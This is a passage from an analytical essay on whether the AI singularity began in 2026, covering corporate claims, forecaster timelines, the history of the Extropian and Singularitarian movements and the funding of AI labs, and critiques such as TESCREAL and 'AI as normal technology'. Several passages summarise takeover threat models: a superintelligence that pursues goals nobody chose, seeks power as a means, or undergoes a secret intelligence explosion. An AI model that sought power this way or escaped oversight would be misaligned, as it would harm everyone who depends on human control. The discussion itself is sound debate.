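The payments company Stripe, run by the brothers Patrick and John Collison, gave the most precise date and the most modest definition. In August 2026 it told its investors that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" (Stripe, 2026). This wording describes a decision about how to run a company, whereas Kahn's version, in which the world entered the singularity on that day, sounds like a discovery. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reports that Stripe also gave the importance of the moment as a reason for staying private.

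The blog FT Alphaville mocked the letter for its "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty", but the passage it quoted is less woolly than most. Stripe says it saw a large bend in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies, and decided to take it seriously. Kahn obtained some of the figures. From January, the number of companies incorporated through Stripe's Atlas service more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year, and the typical new customer was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

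This claim has the merit of being testable, since it would be false if the number of new firms fell back to its old trend. Stripe's customers are a poor sample because the company can gain them from competitors, but the Nasdaq Economic Institute's analysis of official data supports the claim. It found a 20% jump since 2025 in firms with one person and almost no change in larger ones. Still, the figures could all be right without a singularity in anyone else's sense. Small businesses can boom while human affairs continue much as before, and without a machine more intelligent than a person.

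#### Clark's lecture to the IMF

On 17 October 2026, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the fullest case that the singularity had begun. He defined it as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so drastically that people struggle to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it was under way. He published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

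Clark quoted Vinge in support, but his definition leaves out the superhuman minds that Vinge thought essential. It requires only speed, so it is closer to Ulam's sentence about accelerating technology, and many tireless machines of ordinary ability might be enough to meet it.

Clark's evidence came from several sciences. AI had proposed solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, and had often supplied the central idea. Biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch and to find possible drugs, and it could increasingly run laboratory equipment by itself. He stressed that much the same model can do most of this work, so a better model improves many fields at once.

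These examples are strong evidence of what AI can do, but weaker evidence about the speed of science as a whole, the subject of Clark's definition. A drug still has to go through years of trials, and Clark put the general acceleration in "the coming years". The newsletter where he published the lecture calls this the "early stages" of the singularity. When pressed for the year AI would start designing its own successors, he named 2028, according to the podcast and newsletter Wisdom of Crowds. So on Clark's account, the singularity started before the runaway process that Good and Yudkowsky took to be its cause.

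The lecture did come with numbers that anyone can check. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026) sets out the scenarios that Anthropic's economists had prepared for the American economy in 2030, in 2025 prices:

| Scenario | US output in 2030 | Above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No extra effect from AI | $33.5 trillion | – |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% |
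| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% |

The extreme scenario, which 新智元 identifies with the singularity, assumes that AI takes over complex research and improves itself. If the economy followed the baseline through 2026, it would then have to grow by more than 9% a year for four years to reach the level in that scenario. By 2030 it would be growing at 15.4% a year, fast enough to double in under five years but short of Nordhaus's 20% threshold for an economic singularity. An American economy of $34 trillion in 2030 would rule out the extreme scenario. It wouldn't refute Clark, because his definition is about science and one of the scenarios allows for an economy of that size.

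Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential". Someone who uses this term can be wrong about the growth rate but doesn't have to say when anything began.

### The forecasts of late 2026

Other people were still giving dates, and several brought theirs forward in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published new estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A few months earlier, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In the update, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate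 Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait.

In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). It published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown |
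| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |
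| Experts on the same panel | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |

Some of the gap of more than twenty years arises because the forecasts answer different questions. An AI that replaces researchers at one company needs to be good at one kind of work, while the institute's milestone covers every desk job from tax law to translation. Even small differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

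Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The institute's panel answered before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, which Patel gave as a major reason for changing his mind. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. This estimate is more relevant to self-improvement than the mathematical results are, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on evidence from a single company.

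The panel's medians are 21 and 24 years away, inside the range where Armstrong and Sotala found so many earlier predictions. The AI Futures Project and Patel have moved well outside it. Forecasters who expect something within a year or two can't be protecting themselves from embarrassment, which is the motive implied by the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. They may still be wrong, as Yudkowsky was in 2001 when he gave a date less than ten years away.

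The start of 2028 will provide a partial test. Suppose the AI Futures Project's range amounts to a 50% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks by then, and Erdil's figure of 20% covers much the same event but allows an extra year. If such AI exists by the start of 2028, the project will have given that outcome at least 2.5 times as much probability as Erdil did, and a reader who now trusts the two equally should then favor the project by odds of at least 5 to 2. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times as much probability as the project did, and the same reader should favor Erdil by at least 8 to 5.

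## The organisations that spread the idea, and the charge of ideology

A movement that had hoped for the singularity since the 1980s gave early money or encouragement to several of the companies whose leaders declared in 2026 that it had begun. Critics say that this movement gave the AI industry an ideology, and that the industry keeps it because it is good for business. There is plenty of evidence that the movement helped found the companies, but much less that its beliefs still drive them.

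### The Extropians

Max More, a philosophy student in California, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. He and Tom Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990 and started its email list a year later, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. They used "extropy", as the opposite of entropy, to mean the growth of life, intelligence and opportunity. Extropians wanted to live indefinitely and become more intelligent, and most of them wanted governments not to interfere. The Observer (1995) described a movement that mixed Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, comic books and the freezing of the dead. It also reported that members had T-shirts and a special handshake and liked to take new surnames, as More, formerly O'Connor, had done.

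More (2001) compiled a dictionary that gives "hubris" as the collective noun for Extropians and defines "disasterbation" as idly fantasising about catastrophes without asking how likely they are or how to prevent them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who later did more than almost anyone to spread the fear that AI could kill everybody, both wrote for the Extropians' mailing list.

Another member, Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the singularity. Yudkowsky later gave the word a narrower meaning, according to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*. He had found the idea in a library copy of Vinge's stories. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalls agreeing with Vinge at once and then thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he advised other members to avoid the word "Extropian" with outsiders,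 writing, "We are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon."

### An institute, a conference and a school

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined Singularitarians as activists rather than just believers. They had to think it desirable to create an intelligence greater than human, and they had to work for it. Someone who only took chances to help as they arose scored 25% on this principle, while someone who planned and created such chances scored 80%. Another principle excluded anyone who wanted a private singularity, such as a person who hoped to upload first and leave everyone else behind. Under the same principle, anyone who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity had to accept being exterminated too.

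Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set out how to bring about the singularity. That July he founded the Singularity Institute, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of AI. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005. A year later Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran until 2012. Its speakers included doubters, among them the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The institute stayed small, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley.

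Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. It opened the next year at a NASA research centre in California, with backing from Google and other companies. It was a university only in name, where entrepreneurs paid tens of thousands of dollars for courses on fast-moving technologies and the chance to meet investors. The people running it were optimists, while those most worried about superintelligence were at the Singularity Institute. In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit and the institute's name, and the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

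More has mixed feelings about how the movement grew. In a comment on Roots of Progress, he recalls that two graduate students with no money started the Extropy Institute, before Silicon Valley gave millions to its successors.

### An introduction to Peter Thiel

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, a goal few investors then took seriously. Legg already knew the Singularity Institute, and had won a $10,000 Canadian prize bearing its name, according to *Shane Legg*, an old encyclopedia entry. He and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit that August, and Thiel hosted them at a party at his house.

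Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. According to Business Insider, he caught Thiel's attention by talking about how a bishop and a knight in chess are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel then invested about $2.25 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, invested later. He has corrected exaggerated accounts of his part, saying in a reply to the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company.

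Musk and Altman started OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared what Google, which had bought DeepMind, might do with such a machine. Both had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and gave him credit for helping DeepMind raise money and for the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been provoking a critic, but the claim about DeepMind fits the other evidence. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

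So the movement mattered most when general AI was unfashionable and a couple of million dollars could keep a company running. It contributed much less to the technology. The 2012 neural network that convinced most researchers the approach worked came from Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, and large technology companies were soon competing to hire people who could build more. Without the Summit, someone would probably have built much the same systems, though perhaps later and with different people in charge.

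### From hurry to halt

In *Sites*, a post announcing his first essay on the singularity, Yudkowsky (1996) gives readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" But in the *Principles* he describes a possible future in which superintelligent minds see no reason to be fond of us and break us up for spare atoms. He adds that perhaps they would be right and we would agree with them if we were intelligent enough to understand. He also recalls once being sure that "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical", and that being ethical would mean being kind.

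By 2001, Yudkowsky was no longer sure that a superintelligent machine would be kind. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treats benevolence as something that the machine's designers have to build in. On his website, he calls everything he wrote up to 2002 "completely obsolete".

Two decades later Yudkowsky had given up hope that designers would manage it in time. In March 2023 he wrote in TIME that every large training run should stop, and that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. MIRI announced the following January that it was putting policy and public communication first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that because AI systems are trained instead of designed, they end up with goals that nobody chose. A superintelligence, they say, would use the world's resources for those goals, and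 people would not get a second attempt. They want a treaty that would stop anyone from running more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

| | Is a superintelligence kind by default? | Can people make it kind? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Yes | No need | Hurry |
| 2001 | Perhaps not | Yes, with care | Build a friendly one first |
| 2025 | No | Not with present methods | Stop everyone |

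The premise that survived all this is that a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with, so the first one to improve itself may permanently determine the future. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to hurry if the first goals are likely to be good, and to stop if they are not.

A rough calculation shows how finely balanced the choice can be. Suppose a good superintelligence would end death and a bad one would kill everyone. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would lose that many lives. It would also save, on average, 8.3 billion lives multiplied by the increase in the chance of a good outcome. Delay therefore saves lives overall if it raises that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points a year. The young Yudkowsky would have put the increase at zero, because he thought the outcome would be good anyway. The calculation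 counts only people now alive and assumes the machine would have such power.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 argument in which Hanson doubted that one machine would leap ahead of the rest. He expected many firms to improve AI together, much as an economy grows. MIRI itself published the book.

Thiel, by contrast, said in a September 2025 lecture, reported by Gizmodo, that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or "Eliezer".

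### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that people as far apart as Thiel and Yudkowsky still share one ideology. Gebru led research on AI ethics at Google until 2020, and Torres used to belong to the movement they now criticise. In "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, they name this ideology after the initials of seven movements:

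- **Transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism.**
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form the hope of spreading intelligence through space.
- **Rationalism**, here the community around LessWrong.
- **Effective altruism**, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.
- **Longtermism**, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now.

Gebru and Torres argue that the same people and donors are involved in all seven ideologies, that their values descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that these values drive the race to build general AI.

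There is good evidence for the overlap. Max More says the later organisations grew out of his movement. Bostrom was on the Extropians' mailing list before he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The institute, which closed in 2024, shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The claim about eugenics is partly right. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1996 Bostrom wrote on the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. In his 2002 paper on threats to humanity, he mentions "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, but adds that evolution is too slow for this to matter before technology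 overtakes it.

That is evidence about a few influential people. The forerunners disagreed among themselves. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, whom transhumanists also claim as a forerunner, rejected eugenics as authoritarian and unscientific. Most transhumanists today want parents, not the state, to make genetic choices. Gebru and Torres reply that eugenics by private choice can still rank some lives below others. This is a serious objection to selecting embryos for intelligence, but it has little bearing on whether a machine can do AI research.

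Gebru and Torres's claim about what drives the race to build AI fits the years around 2010 better than the present. Companies now build AI because customers pay for it and rivals are building it too, and Meta spent billions on it while its chief AI scientist, LeCun, ridiculed most of what Yudkowsky believes. Gebru and Torres also say that people who want to accelerate AI and people who fear it will end in catastrophe agree about what it could achieve and differ only about the risk. That is often true, but their view of the risk determines whether they want anyone to build it, so a theory of what drives the race has to account for that difference.

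James Hughes, a sociologist who used to run the World Transhumanist Association, responded to an early version of the thesis in 2023 with Eli Sennesh. They called it a conspiracy theory that lumps rivals together and ignores futurists on the left. Hughes had surveyed the association's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007 and found twice as many on the left as conservatives and libertarians combined. Only a minority of transhumanists expected a singularity by 2050. These figures are good evidence against sweeping statements about transhumanists. They are weaker evidence of who had the money, and Hughes himself had complained that libertarians and Singularitarians came to dominate the movement after 2009 with Thiel's help.

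Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) makes a narrower criticism that may be more useful. It examines Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers both extinction and a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A peaceful and sustainable civilisation that stopped inventing things would therefore count as a catastrophe, so a reader who accepts the definition also accepts a good deal of transhumanism. Grba is less convincing on Bostrom's argument about machines. He objects that a program would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's argument assumes only that the program would seek power as a means to another goal.

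### Corporate power and the wish to live for ever

Davis (2021) argues in *Whose Singularity?* that the important question is who will control the machines. He holds that people always develop technology for their own purposes, so nobody should speak of AI as if it evolved by itself. The purpose behind general AI, he argues, is to let wealthy executives escape death and keep their fortunes and authority. He draws on the geographer Joshua Barkan, who holds that states created corporations by law and gave them rights without the duties of citizens. Davis argues that the singularity would complete this process by making corporations the highest authority, answerable to no government.

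Davis cites several projects as evidence. Google set up Calico, a company meant to "solve" death. Thiel funded research on extending life and supported "seasteading", which means building artificial islands outside any country's territory. Google also had barges that Davis says could support themselves in international waters.

The list is weak evidence. Google described its barges as showrooms for new technology and abandoned them in 2014, and Thiel said in 2017 that floating cities were not yet feasible. Spending on longevity shows that some rich people would like to live longer, but not that this is why their companies build AI. Davis also says that futurists keep moving their dates back, although Kurzweil, his main example, has kept his for decades. Yudkowsky's *Principles* expressly rejected a singularity for the few, though this manifesto doesn't bind any company.

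Davis's worry about power still applies without the part about immortality. A handful of companies control the most capable models, along with many of the phones, search engines and networks people use to reach them. If machines come to do most of the work, the owners could become extremely powerful even if none of them wants to live forever.

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, makes the broadest case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" with three attractions. It reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, promises endless growth and so endless profit, and lets believers imagine they can transcend all limits, including death. His best chapters are about physics. He points out that Mars has poisonous soil, almost no air and dangerous radiation, so it would be a poor refuge even from a badly damaged Earth.

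Becker also objects to the idea that growth can continue forever. If the world's energy use grew by 2% a year, it would exceed the sun's output in about 1,500 years. This is a sound argument against unlimited growth and the more cosmic parts of Kurzweil's forecast. It does not refute a forecast for 2030, because an intelligence explosion could happen long before growth reached that limit. Becker's scepticism about AI has to rest on other grounds, mainly his view that current systems are far from human understanding, which has held up much less well than his chapter on Mars.

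Kurzweil's standing with powerful people is partly due to mutual admiration. *Machines of Loving Grace* recalls that Bill Gates once said nobody was better than Kurzweil at predicting the future of AI.

### Treating the change as inevitable

The political scientists Fisher and Severini avoid the question of motive in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). They divide the experts into "transformationalists", who expect general AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman, treat the change as certain, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, call it likely. Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists and sceptics disagree mainly about history and philosophy, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

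In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distanced himself from Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of the people approached had answered, and that about 68% of those who did came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run. Singularitarian assumptions may therefore have shaped what he presented as expert opinion. The bias was probably real but too small to explain the result. The survey also asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and the 29 who replied gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, ten years later than the median for all respondents.

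Fisher and Severini are equally critical of sceptics who fit curves. Modis predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

Fisher and Severini reduce the dispute about growth to whether bottlenecks or innovations multiply faster. If bottlenecks do, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress continues steadily. If innovations multiply faster, each makes the next one easier and a singularity follows. Fisher and Severini say that we cannot tell from the evidence which of these is correct, but METR's search for bottlenecks at Anthropic suggests that this was too pessimistic. They also overstate what a transformationalist has to prove when they require exponential progress, because Sandberg's straight-line model does not need it.

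Their warning about self-fulfilling belief is more important. If enough governments and companies share Vinge's view that a rival will build superintelligence if they don't, they will race to build it, and their belief may bring it about. OpenAI, founded by people afraid of what Google might do, is a fair example. But belief can only hasten something that is possible, and no amount of investment would produce a perpetual-motion machine. So if the race succeeds, the believers will have been right that machines can be superintelligent, and wrong only in saying that nobody had a choice.

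### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a rival forecast. "AI as Normal Technology", their April 2025 essay, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't mean that AI is trivial. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the slow spread of those products through the economy. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to rebuild the factories and reorganise the work. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to be even slower. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used program for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

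They also doubted that machines can far outperform trained people at many real tasks outside games like chess. They predicted that AI would not do much better than skilled human teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Their argument about slow adoption is persuasive for most of the economy and agrees with what Nordhaus found. It is weakest for AI research, where an intelligence explosion would begin, because a laboratory can start using its new model the day it is ready. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic grew within months. The mathematical results of 2026 also count against the idea that chess is a special case, although mathematics, like chess, has clear rules.

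Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their claim. In November 2025 they published a list of points of agreement with members of the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario is close to the opposite of their essay. Both sides accepted that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do everything people do, and that a machine with that ability would not be normal if it arrived soon. Both also thought that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They still disagreed, mostly about dates.

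### When the speaker has an interest

People in this debate have often accused each other of ulterior motives. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that some of the people warning about AI were "CEOs who stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected". Andreessen also has a financial interest, since he stands to make more money without those barriers. Hinton, by contrast, explained his own pessimism by saying he was "mildly depressed".

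A motive can make a statement worthless as evidence without making it false. How far a claim should change a listener's mind depends on how many times more likely the speaker is to make it if it is true than if it is false. If an executive would announce the singularity nine times out of ten in either case, the announcement should neither raise nor lower the listener's confidence in it. Drug companies had billions of dollars at stake when they said in 2020 that their Covid vaccines worked, but the claim was true, and regulators relied on the trials to assess it.

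A statement against the speaker's own interests deserves more weight, because people seldom make one unless they believe it. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing took little sacrifice, and a warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. In June 2026, according to McDowell, Hassabis said he feared a "race to the bottom" among the laboratories and asked for "smart regulation", which would restrain his company but also its competitors.

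In March 2023 Tallinn and Musk signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training its most powerful systems for at least six months. Tallinn held a stake in Anthropic, so a pause could have cost him money. But Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, that same month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up.
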